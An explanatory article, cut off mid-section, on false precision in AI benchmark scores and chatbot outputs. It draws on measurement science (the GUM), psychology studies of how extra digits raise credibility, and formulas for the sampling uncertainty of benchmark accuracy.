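# False Precision in AI Outputs and Evaluations: What Measurement Science Requires of a Reported Number

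## What false precision is and how measurement science states a result

A number has false precision, or spurious precision, when it has more digits than its uncertainty supports. Such numbers appear both in the scores that developers and evaluators publish for AI models and in the estimates and confidence percentages that models give users. Metrology, the science of measurement, has had international rules for stating a result since the 1990s, and most of them apply to both kinds of number.

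Suppose a model correctly answers 174 of the 198 questions in a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule), and its developer publishes the score as 87.88%. The exact percentage is 87.8787..., which repeats forever, so the developer could just as easily have published 87.87879%. Which of those digits mean anything?

The count of right answers is certain, but one more would have moved the score to 88.38% and one fewer to 87.37%, so the second decimal cannot register any real change in the model. Most readers want to know how the model would do on other questions of the same kind, or whether it is better than a rival that scored 86.87%, which is two fewer right answers. For either purpose, the score is uncertain by several percentage points. The reported digits don't show that uncertainty, and extra digits can make a number more persuasive.

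### Four meanings of "precision"

The everyday meaning of "precise" is part of the problem. People call 87.88% "more precise" than 88% because it has more digits, but the number of digits describes only how someone wrote the number down, and a calculator will produce extra digits whatever the inputs.

To metrologists, precision is the closeness of agreement between repeated measurements of the same or similar objects under specified conditions. This definition comes from JCGM (2012), the field's standard vocabulary, which the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology maintains. Laboratories usually express precision as a standard deviation. It is called repeatability when the procedure, operator, equipment and place all stay the same over a short period. When they change, it is called reproducibility, and the spread is normally wider.

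People also say "precise" when they mean close to the truth. Metrologists call this accuracy, and JCGM lists the use of "precision" for it as an error. Metrologists don't give accuracy a numerical value, because nobody knows the true value and so nobody can calculate the distance from it. AI researchers use "accuracy" for a share of correct answers, which is a number. Benchmark accuracy, a model's expected share of correct answers on a benchmark's fixed questions, is therefore a quantity that one can measure more or less accurately in the metrological sense.

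Finally, the precision of a classifier is the share of the items it flags that are flagged correctly. If a spam filter flags 50 messages and 40 of them are spam, its precision is 0.80. This meaning has nothing to do with digits or repeated measurements, although reporting the result as 80.00% would still be false precision.

A kitchen scale shows how much these meanings differ. Suppose a cook puts a 1,000.0 g reference mass on it five times and reads 1,012.3, 1,012.4, 1,012.3, 1,012.3 and 1,012.4 g. The display has five digits, and the standard deviation of the readings is about 0.05 g, which is excellent repeatability for a kitchen. But every reading is about 12 g too high. Fifty more weighings would give a better estimate of the average reading but would not reduce the 12 g error.

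Benchmarks can fail in the same way. A grading script might accept "0.5" and reject "1/2". A model that always gives the same output for the same input will then get 174 marks on every rerun, and the score will be wrong every time.

### The guide and where it came from

The rules for stating a result are in the Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement (GUM). Its core text is JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (JCGM 100:2008).

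The guide originated in 1977, when the International Committee for Weights and Measures (CIPM), the highest authority in metrology, recognized that laboratories had no common way of expressing uncertainty. It asked the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) to address the problem. The BIPM sent a questionnaire to 32 national laboratories, and 21 had replied by early 1979. Almost all wanted a single accepted procedure, but they did not agree on which. In October 1980, experts from 11 laboratories met and wrote a short recommendation, INC-1. The CIPM approved it in 1981, reaffirmed it in 1986, and asked the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) to develop it into a detailed guide.

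INC-1 mainly changed how scientists classify sources of uncertainty. Many had divided errors into random ones, which scatter the readings, and systematic ones, which shift them all together. The working group instead classified the components of uncertainty by how the scientist had estimated each one, either by statistics or by any other means. It asked for every component as a standard deviation so that they could all be combined. The older labels also depend on context, since a component that is random in one measurement can become systematic in another that uses the first result as an input.

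Seven international organizations prepared the original guide in 1993 and set up the JCGM in 1997 to maintain it; an eighth joined in 2005. The 2008 text is the 1995 printing with minor corrections, and ISO sells it as Guide 98-3. Since 2017 the committee has used the name GUM for a suite of documents. JCGM's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023), or GUM-1:2023, introduces the suite, and the 2008 text is due to become Part 3. Other parts cover measurement models, conformity with specifications, and simulation for cases where the simple formulas fail. Parts still to come include one on Bayesian methods.

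Only part of this applies to a test score. The 2008 text is mainly about well-defined physical quantities, but JCGM now describes measurement as an experimental or computational process and allows the thing measured to be a "virtual object". The vocabulary already treats counts and ratios as quantities, and 174 out of 198 is both. The requirement to compare the result with a measurement standard is harder to meet. A benchmark question has no chain of calibrations like the one that links a gram on the kitchen scale to the definition of the kilogram, and can be traced only to whoever wrote it. So traceability does not carry over to test scores, at least not yet. The arithmetic of uncertainty does, because it needs only a defined quantity and an honest list of what could have made the figure come out differently.

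### From the measurand to an interval

The measurand is the quantity that a measurement is meant to determine. The more precisely one wants to measure it, the more fully one must first define it. JCGM gives the example of a steel bar about one metre long. "The length of the bar" is a sufficient definition for stating its length to the millimetre. To state it to the micrometre, one must also specify the temperature and pressure, because both affect its length. Similarly, "the model's score" may be a sufficient definition for a result of "nearly 90%", but a score to two decimals requires specifying at least the model version, the prompt and the sampling settings.

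Measurement uncertainty is the spread of values that one could reasonably attribute to the quantity being measured, given what one knows. Error is the gap between the result and the true value. It is normally unknowable, and it may be very small even when the uncertainty is large. A stated uncertainty does not account for blunders in recording or analysing the data, or for a systematic effect that nobody has noticed, such as the one from that grading script.

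A standard uncertainty, written u, is an uncertainty expressed as a standard deviation. A Type A evaluation calculates it statistically from repeated observations. If n independent readings have standard deviation s, the standard uncertainty of their average is s/√n. A Type B evaluation uses any other information, such as a calibration certificate, a manufacturer's specification, a handbook or experience with similar equipment.

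One of the guide's examples has both Type A and Type B components. A technician measures a voltage repeatedly and gets an average of 0.928571 V, with a Type A standard uncertainty of 12 µV (millionths of a volt). The manufacturer's specification implies that the meter may be off by up to 15 µV in either direction. With no reason to favour any value inside those limits, the technician treats them all as equally likely. The Type B component is the standard deviation of this flat distribution, which is its half-width divided by √3, or 8.7 µV.

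According to JCGM, an uncertainty based on an assumption (a Type B evaluation) can be as reliable as one calculated from data (a Type A evaluation), especially when the observations are few. A standard deviation from ten readings is itself uncertain by about 24%, and one from fifty readings is still uncertain by 10%.

The next step is to combine the components. If the result depends on several inputs that are uncorrelated, the combined standard uncertainty is

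u_c = √( Σ (c_i u_i)² )

where u_i is the standard uncertainty of input i and c_i is its sensitivity coefficient, the amount by which the result changes per unit change in that input. In the voltage example both coefficients are 1, so u_c = √(12² + 8.7²), or about 15 µV. Because the terms are squared, the largest one dominates. A hundred times as many readings would cut the 12 µV to 1.2 µV, yet the combined figure would only fall to 8.8 µV. Past a certain point more data of the same kind buys almost nothing.

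The formula above applies only when the errors are uncorrelated. Suppose a laboratory calibrates ten 1,000-ohm resistors against one standard whose own uncertainty is 0.1 ohm, then wires them in series. The formula gives an uncertainty of 0.32 ohm for the total resistance. The correct uncertainty is 1 ohm, because an error in the standard shifts all ten calibrated values in the same direction, so the errors add instead of canceling. Using the formula for an average over ten benchmarks that share one automated grader risks the same mistake.

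A standard uncertainty describes a fairly narrow band. With a normal distribution, about a third of the plausible values lie outside it. Where safety or money is at stake people want a wider one, and for this they use the expanded uncertainty

U = k u_c

in which k is the coverage factor, typically between 2 and 3. If the distribution is close to normal and the estimate of u_c rests on enough data, k = 2 gives an interval with roughly 95% coverage and k = 3 one with roughly 99%. The voltage then becomes 0.928571 V ± 0.000030 V, with k = 2. The multiplication adds no information, so whoever reports U has to report k as well. Otherwise the next user cannot get back to the standard uncertainty, and cannot tell whether "± 2" means one standard deviation or two.

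In clause 6.2.2, JCGM reserves the term "confidence interval" for cases that meet certain conditions, one of which is that every component comes from a Type A evaluation. In classical statistics, 95% confidence means that if one repeatedly drew new samples and computed an interval from each, 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. A Type B component is not based on such repeated samples. The flat distribution for the meter's fault expresses a degree of belief, not how often faults occur in a population. Once that belief is included in the sum, the 95% is partly a judgement too, so JCGM describes the result with a "level of confidence" or a coverage probability, although most people would call it a 95% confidence interval.

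This distinction is useful for AI scores. A margin calculated only from the statistics of the questions may be a good confidence interval for what it covers, but it doesn't account for errors in the answer key. If someone widens the margin to allow for those errors, based on a small audit and some experience, the new interval is a more honest statement of the uncertainty but can no longer be called a confidence interval.

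### What a report owes its readers

Clause 7 of the guide is about reporting, and the general duty in it is simple. Others who may need to re-evaluate the measurement should have all the information they need to do so. In practice that means describing how one got from the raw observations to the result, listing every component of uncertainty and how one evaluated it, and giving all corrections and constants with their sources. The analysis should be clear enough for another person to repeat the calculation. When in doubt, too much information is better than too little. (The same clause warns against excessive digits.)

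JCGM suggests testing a reported result by asking whether someone could update it later if new information became available. A bare 87.88% fails this test because, if three of the 198 answers in the key turn out to be wrong, an outsider who has only the percentage cannot correct the score. With the model's answer to each question and the grading rule, they could correct it in minutes.

Everyday measurements can often be reported without a stated uncertainty. A greengrocer's scale shows only a weight, which is acceptable because periodic inspection keeps the scale within known limits that anyone can look up. AI leaderboards also show scores without uncertainty, but they generally have no comparable inspections.

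### How metrology came to AI

Google Research made an early attempt to apply this framework to AI. In *Metrology for AI*, Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo (2019) proposed treating a benchmark as an instrument and publishing its characteristics, as a manufacturer does for a micrometer. One of these is resolution, the smallest change in the measurand that produces a visible change in the reading. On a digital display, they note, resolution depends on how many of the digits one can meaningfully interpret.

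Welty and colleagues' test case was WS353, a list of 353 word pairs that people had rated for similarity on a scale from 0 to 10. More than 1,500 publications had cited it. Researchers typically scored a system by the rank correlation between its ratings and the average human rating, and four systems had published scores of 0.739, 0.784, 0.810 and 0.841. Welty and colleagues recomputed the correlations against each of thirteen human raters separately. For any one system, the highest and lowest correlations differed by about 0.4. None of the six pairwise comparisons between systems came near statistical significance (the p-values ran from 0.19 to 0.72). The paper concludes that the instrument cannot measure the difference between the four systems, although their three-decimal scores appear to show steady progress.

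That is probably too harsh. The published scores averaged the raters, which is steadier than using any single one, and the test seems to have ignored that the same thirteen people judged every system. When the team collected new ratings twice, the systems also kept their order, but their scores changed so much that the lowest original score was higher than the highest score in the second new set. So the ranking may well have been real, but the decimals in the scores depended on the particular group of raters.

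*Benchmarks as Microscopes* (Saxon, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) calls for a separate profession of "model metrology" because the people who build language models also build the tests. It criticizes the choice of measurand, the quantity a test is meant to measure, more than the lack of error bars. Scores on general benchmarks did not reveal that Air Canada's customer service chatbot would promise a discount the airline did not offer, which the airline then had to pay. The paper proposes tests for narrow, well-specified tasks, with new questions generated each time. Uncertainty calculations cannot fix a badly chosen test, because even a correctly calculated interval would describe the wrong quantity.

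National metrology institutes, which keep each country's measurement standards, have taken an interest in AI. *The role of national metrology institutes in artificial intelligence and machine learning*, from the UK's National Physical Laboratory (NPL), argues for their involvement because they are independent of AI companies, are used to tracing a figure back to its origins, and know how to evaluate uncertainty. It also acknowledges that metrology is slow and that the institutes have less money and fewer staff than the large technology firms.

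Governments have begun to pay for this work. NPL (2026) announced a Centre for AI Measurement in January 2026. The contract is worth £10.5 million before tax over four years, according to Find Tender's notice, *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026). The aims include research on evaluation and performance measures, with a focus on highly capable systems. In December 2025, the international network of government AI safety institutes took a new name and a new mandate centred on measurement and evaluation (CADE, *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*).

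So far, the institutes have worked mostly with AI that relies on physical measurements. The four European projects that NPL lists, for example, concern heart traces, mammograms, wearable sensors and pollen classification. A language model's score on 198 questions involves no physical measurement, so adapting the GUM to it will take more work.

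## Why extra digits make a number more credible

Readers rarely see how someone arrived at a number, so they judge it partly by how it looks, including how many digits it has. In conversation, the number of digits is a fair guide to what the speaker knows, and experiments show that listeners use it. It is less clear whether people judge numbers from machines the same way.

### What listeners infer from digits

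Suppose two sports fans describe the same marathon. One says the winner took 2 hours 48 minutes, and the other says 2 hours 48 minutes 2.92 seconds. In *The power of precise numbers*, Zhang and Schwarz (2013) put this case to 45 people. Although neither fan had mentioned the runner-up, 82% thought the more precise report was more likely to mean a close finish.

The usual explanation comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued in 1975 that listeners assume speakers are trying to be helpful. Helpful speakers say only what they have grounds for (the maxim of quality), give as much information as the listener needs but no more (quantity), stay relevant (relation) and speak simply (manner). Someone who follows these rules would mention hundredths of a second only if they knew them and thought they mattered.

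Suppose people who know a figure state it exactly 80% of the time, and people who are guessing give an exact figure only 20% of the time. Someone who knows is then four times as likely to give an exact figure as someone who is guessing. A listener who was 50% sure that the speaker knows should be 80% sure after hearing an exact figure. But if a source prints every digit whether or not the digits are accurate, as the kitchen scale that reads 12 g too high does, an exact figure is equally likely in both cases and the listener should stay at 50%.

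Speakers have a reason to give fewer digits, because a more precise answer is easier to get wrong. Yaniv and Foster (1995) called the coarseness of an estimate its "graininess", and described choosing it as a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. Welsh, Navarro and Begg (2011), in *Number Preference, Precision and Implicit Confidence*, illustrate this with the height of Mount Everest, which they take as 8,844.43 m. One person answers "9 km" and another "8,925 metres". The second answer is closer, at 81 m off against 156 m. But if we read each answer as accurate to within half of its last unit, "9 km" means 8.5 to 9.5 km, which includes the true height, while "8,925 metres" means 8,924.5 to 8,925.5 m, which misses it by 80 m.

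Welsh and colleagues tested whether people choose their digits this way by showing 40 people a list of 40 facts and then quizzing them on 20. Every correct answer was a four-digit number that did not end in zero, but about half of the participants' answers (410 of 800) ended in zero. People gave more exact answers when they felt surer (the correlation averaged 0.42) and, less strongly, when their answers were closer to the truth (0.22). Among those who varied their rounding, exactness and accuracy still had an average correlation of 0.18 with confidence held constant, so the digits held some information that the confidence ratings missed. These relationships are weak, so a listener who goes by digits does only slightly better than chance.

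Seven of the 40 participants never rounded. Their average error was 23.3%, against 12.6% for the others, and they were slightly less confident. Welsh and colleagues think these people typed more or less meaningless final digits when they didn't know the right ones. Seven is a small group, but anyone who took extra digits as a sign of knowledge would have trusted the people whose answers were less accurate on average.

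### Judged confidence and preferred advice

Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer (2014) asked 187 undergraduates to read ten questions with other people's supposed answers and estimate how confident each person had been. Some answers were exact, such as "2,611 miles", and others round, such as "2,600 miles", according to InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence* (2013). The students judged people who gave more precise answers to be more confident. Decimals had the same effect. The Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* gives the example of 20.85 miles and 21 miles.

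In their other experiment, 163 paid participants guessed the prices of products using suggestions from an audience, some round ("$60") and some exact ("$63"). When participants chose which audience members would advise them in later rounds, they preferred those who had given exact prices. This goes further than the result with the students, since people can think someone is confident without wanting their advice. Oppenheimer told InvestmentNews that precision could also backfire, because more specific statements are easier to get wrong and legal research suggests that people become more sceptical of someone who was confident and mistaken.

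*How numeric advice precision affects advice taking* (Schultze and Loschelder, 2020), a preregistered study with 195 participants, measured how far people followed numerical advice as it became more precise. They followed it more as precision increased, with no drop at the highest levels, although some extra digits made no difference. People also followed advice more when they thought it was of higher quality, and perceived quality statistically accounted for the effect of precision. The study did not manipulate perceived quality, so it cannot establish that perceived quality caused the effect.

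Preregistration matters here because the older results look too consistent. *The too-much precision effect* (Loschelder, Friese and colleagues, 2016) reports that all 49 studies on the effect of precision published by March 2016 found that more precise numbers influence people's judgments more. Even if the effect is real and each study had an 80% chance of detecting it, the chance that all 49 would succeed is less than 1 in 50,000. Some failures probably went unpublished, in which case the typical published effect is too large.

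A number is not always more credible than a vaguer statement. In *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019), 258 people read about a financial adviser who forecast whether a stock would rise. Some advisers said that a rise was "unlikely", and others that it had "about a 20% chance". When the stock rose, participants found the adviser who had used the number more credible, by 0.96 standard deviations. When it fell, they found the one who had said "unlikely" more credible, by 0.80. The choice between "likely" and "about a 70% chance" made no difference. Collins and Mandel suggest that "unlikely" sounds like advice not to buy, so an adviser who says it gets more blame if the stock rises and more credit if it falls. The experiment compared words with round numbers, not short numbers with long ones, but it shows that a number's credibility can depend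 on the outcome.

### When precision backfires

Most of the early evidence came from amateurs. Loschelder and colleagues ran five negotiation experiments with 1,320 people, including professionals. An opening price in a negotiation works as an anchor, which means that people start from it and usually adjust too little. A stronger anchor keeps them closer to the opening price.

In one experiment, 230 members of the public and 223 estate agents in Germany read a detailed listing for a house and stated the most they would pay. The asking price was always close to €980,000, but it had between two and eight significant digits. Some people saw €980,000 and others €981,218.37. Among members of the public, each extra digit was associated with a maximum about €30,000 higher. On the curve that Loschelder and colleagues fitted for the agents, the maximum rose from about €640,000 at two digits to €725,000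 at five, then fell to €615,000 at eight. Jewellers valuing a diamond necklace showed a similar pattern, with a peak at about five digits.

The difference in curvature between experts and amateurs fell just short of significance in two experiments (p = .067 and .083) but is clear in the pooled data from all five. Among amateurs, the correlation was 0.21 for a straight-line effect of precision and roughly zero for a rise and fall. Experts showed the opposite pattern, with roughly zero for the straight line and 0.23 for the rise and fall.

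The backlash was not only about cents. In another experiment, estate agents imagined buying a chemical plant priced at €26,000,000, €25,750,000 or €25,748,637. They would pay most at the middle price, even though it was lower than the round one. Car salespeople and recruiters showed the same pattern:

| Most that the professionals would pay | Round price | Moderately precise | Very precise | Very precise, with reasons |
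|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical plant (estate agents) | €19.6 million | €22.0 million | €19.9 million | not tested |
| Used car (salespeople) | €22,400 | €23,900 | €20,900 | €23,400 |
| Starting salary (recruiters) | €41,700 | €43,400 | €42,000 | €43,300 |

Loschelder and colleagues attribute this to judgements of competence. Professionals know how people in their trade usually set prices, so a seller who opens with a price exact to the cent looks inept to them. Car mechanics, who know cars but rarely negotiate sales, reacted like amateurs: they were willing to pay more as the price became more exact.

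As the last column shows, the backlash disappeared when the other party gave reasons. The car's seller said that he had adjusted an expert's appraisal to account for dealer inspections, a small scratch and long-distance use. Salespeople who heard this explanation would pay about €2,400 more than those who saw the same precise price without it. Recruiters also showed a gain, but it was only marginally significant. The explanation could not justify a price to the cent. Loschelder and colleagues leave open whether an empty reason would work as well, which matters for chatbots because they can supply a plausible reason for almost any figure.

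General scepticism may protect some readers too. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* reports that people who score low on a test of reflective thinking take a forecaster's high confidence as a sign of expertise, while more reflective people tend to take it as a sign of incompetence unless the situation is predictable. Forecasters also look more expert if their confidence varies between predictions, and a source that always gives two decimals lacks that variation.

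AI researchers may not react to an over-precise benchmark score as the estate agents did to the house price. Loschelder and colleagues expect the backlash only where round numbers are the norm, and doubt it would occur in stock trading, where exact prices are normal. Scores with one or two decimals are normal in AI, so an expert may see nothing odd in 87.88%.

### The rival explanation: a finer mental scale

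Janiszewski and Uy (2008) proposed that people adjust away from a number in smaller steps when the number is more precise. Someone who starts at $30 may adjust in steps of a dollar, and someone who starts at $29.75 in steps of 25 cents. After six steps down, one is at $24 and the other at $28.25. This would explain the effect of exact prices without reference to the speaker. In their experiments, people stayed closer to anchors such as 3.998 or 4.002 than to 4, although the anchors were almost equal.

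If extra digits make a number more credible because of what readers believe about the speaker, readers who know that an AI system prints digits automatically should be able to ignore them. That knowledge may not help if the digits instead affect readers by setting a mental scale.

The experts' results count against the mental-scale explanation, because a finer scale should make extra digits more influential for everybody. The effect of giving reasons also counts against it, because reasons change how the seller looks but not the price. Loschelder and colleagues also tried to measure both mechanisms. They asked participants to rate the other party's competence, and counted the non-zero digits in participants' counteroffers as a sign of how fine a scale they were using. Competence ratings helped to account for the effect in all five experiments, but the digit count did not help in any of them.

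That is good evidence for the competence explanation, but it doesn't rule out the other. Among the amateurs who valued the house, competence ratings accounted for about €14,000 of the €30,000 effect per digit (95% interval: €6,000 to €24,000), which leaves about half of the effect unexplained. The digits in a counteroffer are also an indirect measure of a mental scale, since someone could adjust the price in small steps and still round the final offer.

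Zhang and Schwarz also separated the explanations, but by varying whether the digits were relevant. They told students that LeBron James, ranked fifth among basketball players by shooting percentage, had made either 50.2% or 50% of his shots. Students asked to estimate the eighth-ranked player's percentage gave an average of 47.3% after the exact number and 41.0% after the round one. The difference was 1.27 standard deviations, a very large effect from only 95 students split into four groups. For the player ranked 108th, the average estimates were 27.9% and 32.0%, a difference in the opposite direction that was not significant.

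A finer scale should have kept both sets of estimates closer to James's figure, whereas under Grice's rules a decimal matters only for a close competitor. A follow-up with 70 students checked that people had not simply ignored James when they estimated the 108th player. Students who heard nothing about him guessed 42%, while those who heard either version of his figure guessed about 33%, which shows that they had used the number but not its decimal.

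The two explanations can both be true. Zhang and Schwarz suggest that people may form a fine-grained picture of a number only when its digits seem informative. Loschelder and colleagues think that judgements of competence matter more in social settings and that the mental scale may matter more elsewhere. Someone reading a column of computer output alone might be in a non-social setting of this kind.

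### Numbers from a machine

Zhang and Schwarz also tested a computer as the source of the number. They asked 112 people online to estimate what retailers pay for a DVD drive that sells for either $29.75 or $30. Half learned that this was the price at a major retailer. The other half picked three shops from a list, saw a message that the computer was fetching and calculating prices, and then saw the same figure presented as the shops' average price.

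When the price came from the retailer, people estimated the cost at $4.70 below the exact price and $8.20 below the round one, a difference of 0.82 standard deviations. When it came from the computer, their estimates were $8.10 below the exact price and $7.60 below the round one, so the extra digits had no detectable effect. Zhang and Schwarz conclude that people expect a human, but not a program, to choose a number with the listener in mind.

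The result fits the theory, but it is weak evidence for a general rule about machines. There were about 28 people per condition, and the key test, whether the effect of digits differed between the two sources, gave p < .04. The sources also differed in how they arrived at the price, as well as in whether they were human. A retailer chooses a price such as $29.75, while an average of three prices will often have odd cents anyway. People may have discounted the digits because they came from an average, and might have done the same if a shop assistant had calculated it.

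Later evidence suggests the opposite. In *When do you trust AI?*, Kim, Giroux and Lee (2021) varied whether AI recommendations presented numerical information precisely or imprecisely. Across five studies, the precise format led to better evaluations and a greater intention to act on the recommendation. In three of the studies, trust statistically accounted for the effect. The effect also depended on the accuracy of the AI's information and the quality of the recommended product.

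The two papers do not strictly contradict each other. Zhang and Schwarz measured how far people moved from a price, while Kim and colleagues measured how much people trusted and liked a recommendation. The machines also differed, since Zhang and Schwarz's program averaged three prices, which requires no judgement. A recommendation system seems to assess something, so its users may take extra digits as a sign of a finer assessment.

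That second inference does not require a speaker. Some people believe that machines are by nature more accurate, objective and precise than humans. MDLinx's *AI disagreement may shake patients' trust in doctors* describes research in which disagreement from an AI affected medical uncertainty especially strongly among people with this belief. If extra digits suggest careful calculation to such readers, a machine's number could gain credibility because no human chose it. None of these experiments tested that directly.

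### Is a chatbot a speaker or a procedure?

A chatbot blurs the distinction that Zhang and Schwarz relied on. Like the price program, it calculates its output, but it answers in sentences and appears to adapt to the person asking. Porrini, Surian and Pouscoulous note in *How speaker cooperation and knowledge prime scalar implicatures* that theories of implied meaning generally require a speaker who is cooperative and knowledgeable. Do people think of a chatbot that way?

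Mayn, Loy and Demberg (2024), in *Capable but not cooperative?*, tested this with a guessing game. In a typical round, the participant sees a red square, a red circle and a third object, and receives the message "red". The sender could have said "circle" but had no word for "square", so a thoughtful sender who says "red" more likely means the square. The 40 participants, who believed that ChatGPT had sent the messages, divided 100 points among the three objects according to how likely each was to be the one the sender meant.

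On average they gave 60 points to the object this reasoning picks out. In an earlier experiment with the same game, participants gave it 71 points when they believed the sender was an adult and 57 when they believed it was a four-year-old. Someone guessing between the two red objects would give it 50. So people read less into ChatGPT's choice of words than into an adult's. Yet when the researchers asked afterwards, most participants were confident that ChatGPT could do the necessary reasoning. They seem to have thought it could choose its words carefully without counting on it to do so.

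Most of the participants had little experience with ChatGPT, and people who use it daily may respond differently. How the machine is described can matter too. In a 2023 experiment cited by Mayn and colleagues, people took a human partner's point of view into account more than a computer's, until the researchers stressed that the computer was a collaborator with a shared goal. Companies already call their chatbots assistants, which probably encourages users to treat them as speakers.

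The same three researchers give a way to formalize this uncertainty in *Beliefs About the Speaker's Reasoning Ability Influence Pragmatic Interpretation* (2025). In their model the listener gives a weight λ, between 0 and 1, to the possibility that the speaker chooses messages carefully, and 1 − λ to the possibility that the speaker picks any true message at random. One can adapt this to digits with the made-up percentages from earlier. Suppose a user thinks it equally likely (λ = 0.5) that a chatbot fits its digits to its knowledge, as people do, or that it always prints an exact figure. The probability of an exact figure is then

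0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.9 if the chatbot knows the answer, and

0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.6 if it is guessing.

The exact figure is now only 1.5 times as likely from a chatbot that has the relevant information as from one that doesn't, down from four times. A user who started out 50% sure that the chatbot had the information should end up 60% sure, not 80%. Discounting the digits is reasonable, but even 60% is too high if the chatbot gives just as many digits when it lacks the information.

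Recent experiments with conversational AI have mostly varied features other than the number of digits. In Su's *How Supportive and Precise AI Communication Styles Influence Adherence to AI Advice*, a University of Washington thesis, 227 people read a chatbot's advice on account security or face masks in either a supportive style or a "precise" one, which meant short and well organized. The precise style raised trust in the chatbot's competence by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale, but the effect was only marginally significant (p = .079). Both versions of the mask advice told people to wash their hands for at least 20 seconds, so the result isn't evidence about the effect of extra digits.

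Confident wording seems to have a clearer effect. Aalborg University's *Do you trust the chatbot?* describes an experiment in which people rated a chatbot's confident answers as more credible and more often chose the chatbot as their main source. The experiment had only 24 participants, so it can't show much about how common this effect is. Some participants also distrusted answers that were too assertive, much as the estate agents distrusted a price given to the cent.

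There is also evidence that numerical advice from AI influences people about as much as advice from a human expert. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), people made a forecast, saw advice and then revised their forecast. They moved 55% of the way towards the advice when it came from either a personal AI or a human expert, and 65% when it came from a company's own AI, though the intervals around all three figures overlap widely. The experiment did not vary how many digits the advice had.

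Of the experiments on AI discussed here, only those of Kim and colleagues isolate the effect of the number's format, and they predate ChatGPT. Researchers could test this effect directly and cheaply by giving people the same chatbot answer with two, four or six digits, telling half of them that it came from a person, and measuring how far each group revises its own estimates. Repeating this over a long conversation would be harder but closer to how people use these systems. As *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) points out, studies of trust in AI have mostly used fixed formats such as yes-or-no cues, and nobody yet knows how people adjust their trust over repeated natural conversations.

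A benchmark score published as 87.88% may have two decimal places only because of a spreadsheet's default setting. A script calculates the score, but a developer decides to print it that way, and readers who attribute the figure to the developer may assume that someone thought the second decimal worth reporting.

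## Defining the score and calculating its sampling uncertainty

How many digits of 87.88% to report depends on the score's uncertainty, which depends on what the score measures. Getting 174 of 198 questions right could measure how well the model does on those particular questions, or how well it would do on others like them. The best estimate is the same in both cases, but the uncertainty differs.

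### Two accuracies from one set of answers

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) formally separated benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in February as report AI 800-3. Benchmark accuracy covers only the benchmark's fixed questions, while generalized accuracy is the model's expected share of correct answers across all potential similar questions.

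NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, lets evaluators choose whether a score should describe only a fixed set of questions, but notes that they often want to make broader statements about a model. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, is stricter and accepts a fixed set as the target only in special cases, such as a driving theory test whose published questions are meant to be memorized, or a famous unsolved problem that matters for its own sake.

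A score can vary for two reasons. The model may answer the same question differently next time, because language models normally choose their words partly at random, and the benchmark's creators could have picked easier or harder questions. Both make generalized accuracy uncertain, but only the model's randomness affects benchmark accuracy, which treats the questions as fixed. The same answers therefore give a narrower interval for benchmark accuracy than for generalized accuracy.

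To put this in symbols, let p_i be the model's chance of answering question i correctly. Let B be the variance of these chances between questions, and let W be the average of p_i(1 − p_i), which is the variance within a question from one run to the next. With n questions and r runs of each, the standard uncertainties are

u = √( W / (n r) ) for benchmark accuracy, and

u = √( (B + W/r) / n ) for generalized accuracy.

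Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) use both formulas in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, and assume that the questions and runs are independent.

If a model always gives the same answers, W is zero and its benchmark accuracy of 174/198 has no sampling uncertainty. Its generalized accuracy is still uncertain, and rerunning the benchmark cannot measure that uncertainty. Wang criticizes evaluators who rerun a benchmark and report only the spread of the scores, because that spread leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of questions.

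### The basic standard error

Much of the advice on error bars for language models builds on *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, by Miller (2024) of Anthropic. At the time, developers usually printed the highest score in bold without checking whether the lead could be due to chance. Meta's report on its Llama 3 models was an exception. Miller proposed treating the questions as random draws from an unseen "super-population", which makes generalized accuracy the measurand.

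Suppose the model has probability p of correctly answering a randomly drawn question. The answer scores 1 with probability p and 0 with probability 1 − p, so the average score is p. The variance is the average squared distance from p:

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

The standard deviation of a single answer is the square root of this. Dividing it by √n, as for any average of independent readings, gives the standard uncertainty of the score:

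u = √( p(1 − p) / n )

Nobody knows p, so one uses the observed share instead. For 174 out of 198,

u = √( 0.879 × 0.121 / 198 ) = 0.023, or 2.3 percentage points.

With k = 2, the expanded uncertainty U is 4.6 points, and the interval runs from 83.2% to 92.5%. This is a Type A evaluation because it uses only the statistics of the answers.

The interval is for generalized accuracy, because the derivation assumes that both the question and the answer are drawn at random. The variance p(1 − p) equals B + W. With only one run per question, we can't tell how much of that total is W, so we can't calculate the interval for benchmark accuracy. The 2.3 points are only an upper limit on the standard uncertainty of benchmark accuracy.

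Published standard errors are close to those the formula gives. The research group Epoch AI reports standard errors of 2 to 3.2 points for models it has tested on GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of 198 difficult science questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 84.8% with a standard error of 2.6 points, which matches the formula. Grok 4 scored 87% with a standard error of 2 points, lower than the 2.4 the formula gives, probably because Epoch averaged several runs.

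The weak point is the assumption that questions are drawn at random, because no benchmark creator has a list of all possible science questions to sample from. Zhou and colleagues tested models on the latest public problems from the programming site LeetCode, and they call the wider population of problems an idealization even for their own data. The 4.6 points are best understood as the uncertainty about the score on another set of questions that similar people wrote and selected in a similar way. They do not account for how such questions differ from real scientific work.

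Miller suggests printing the standard error in parentheses under each score, along with the number of questions. If questions can earn partial credit, the standard error uses the observed variance of the scores instead of p(1 − p). The Llama 3 report used p(1 − p) for these questions too, which tends to make the confidence intervals too wide.

### Questions that come in groups

The formula treats every question as a separate draw, but reading tests often ask several questions about one passage. A model that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong, so ten questions about one passage provide less information than ten questions about ten passages.

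For such tests, Miller recommends clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences. It adds a term to the ordinary variance for questions that belong together:

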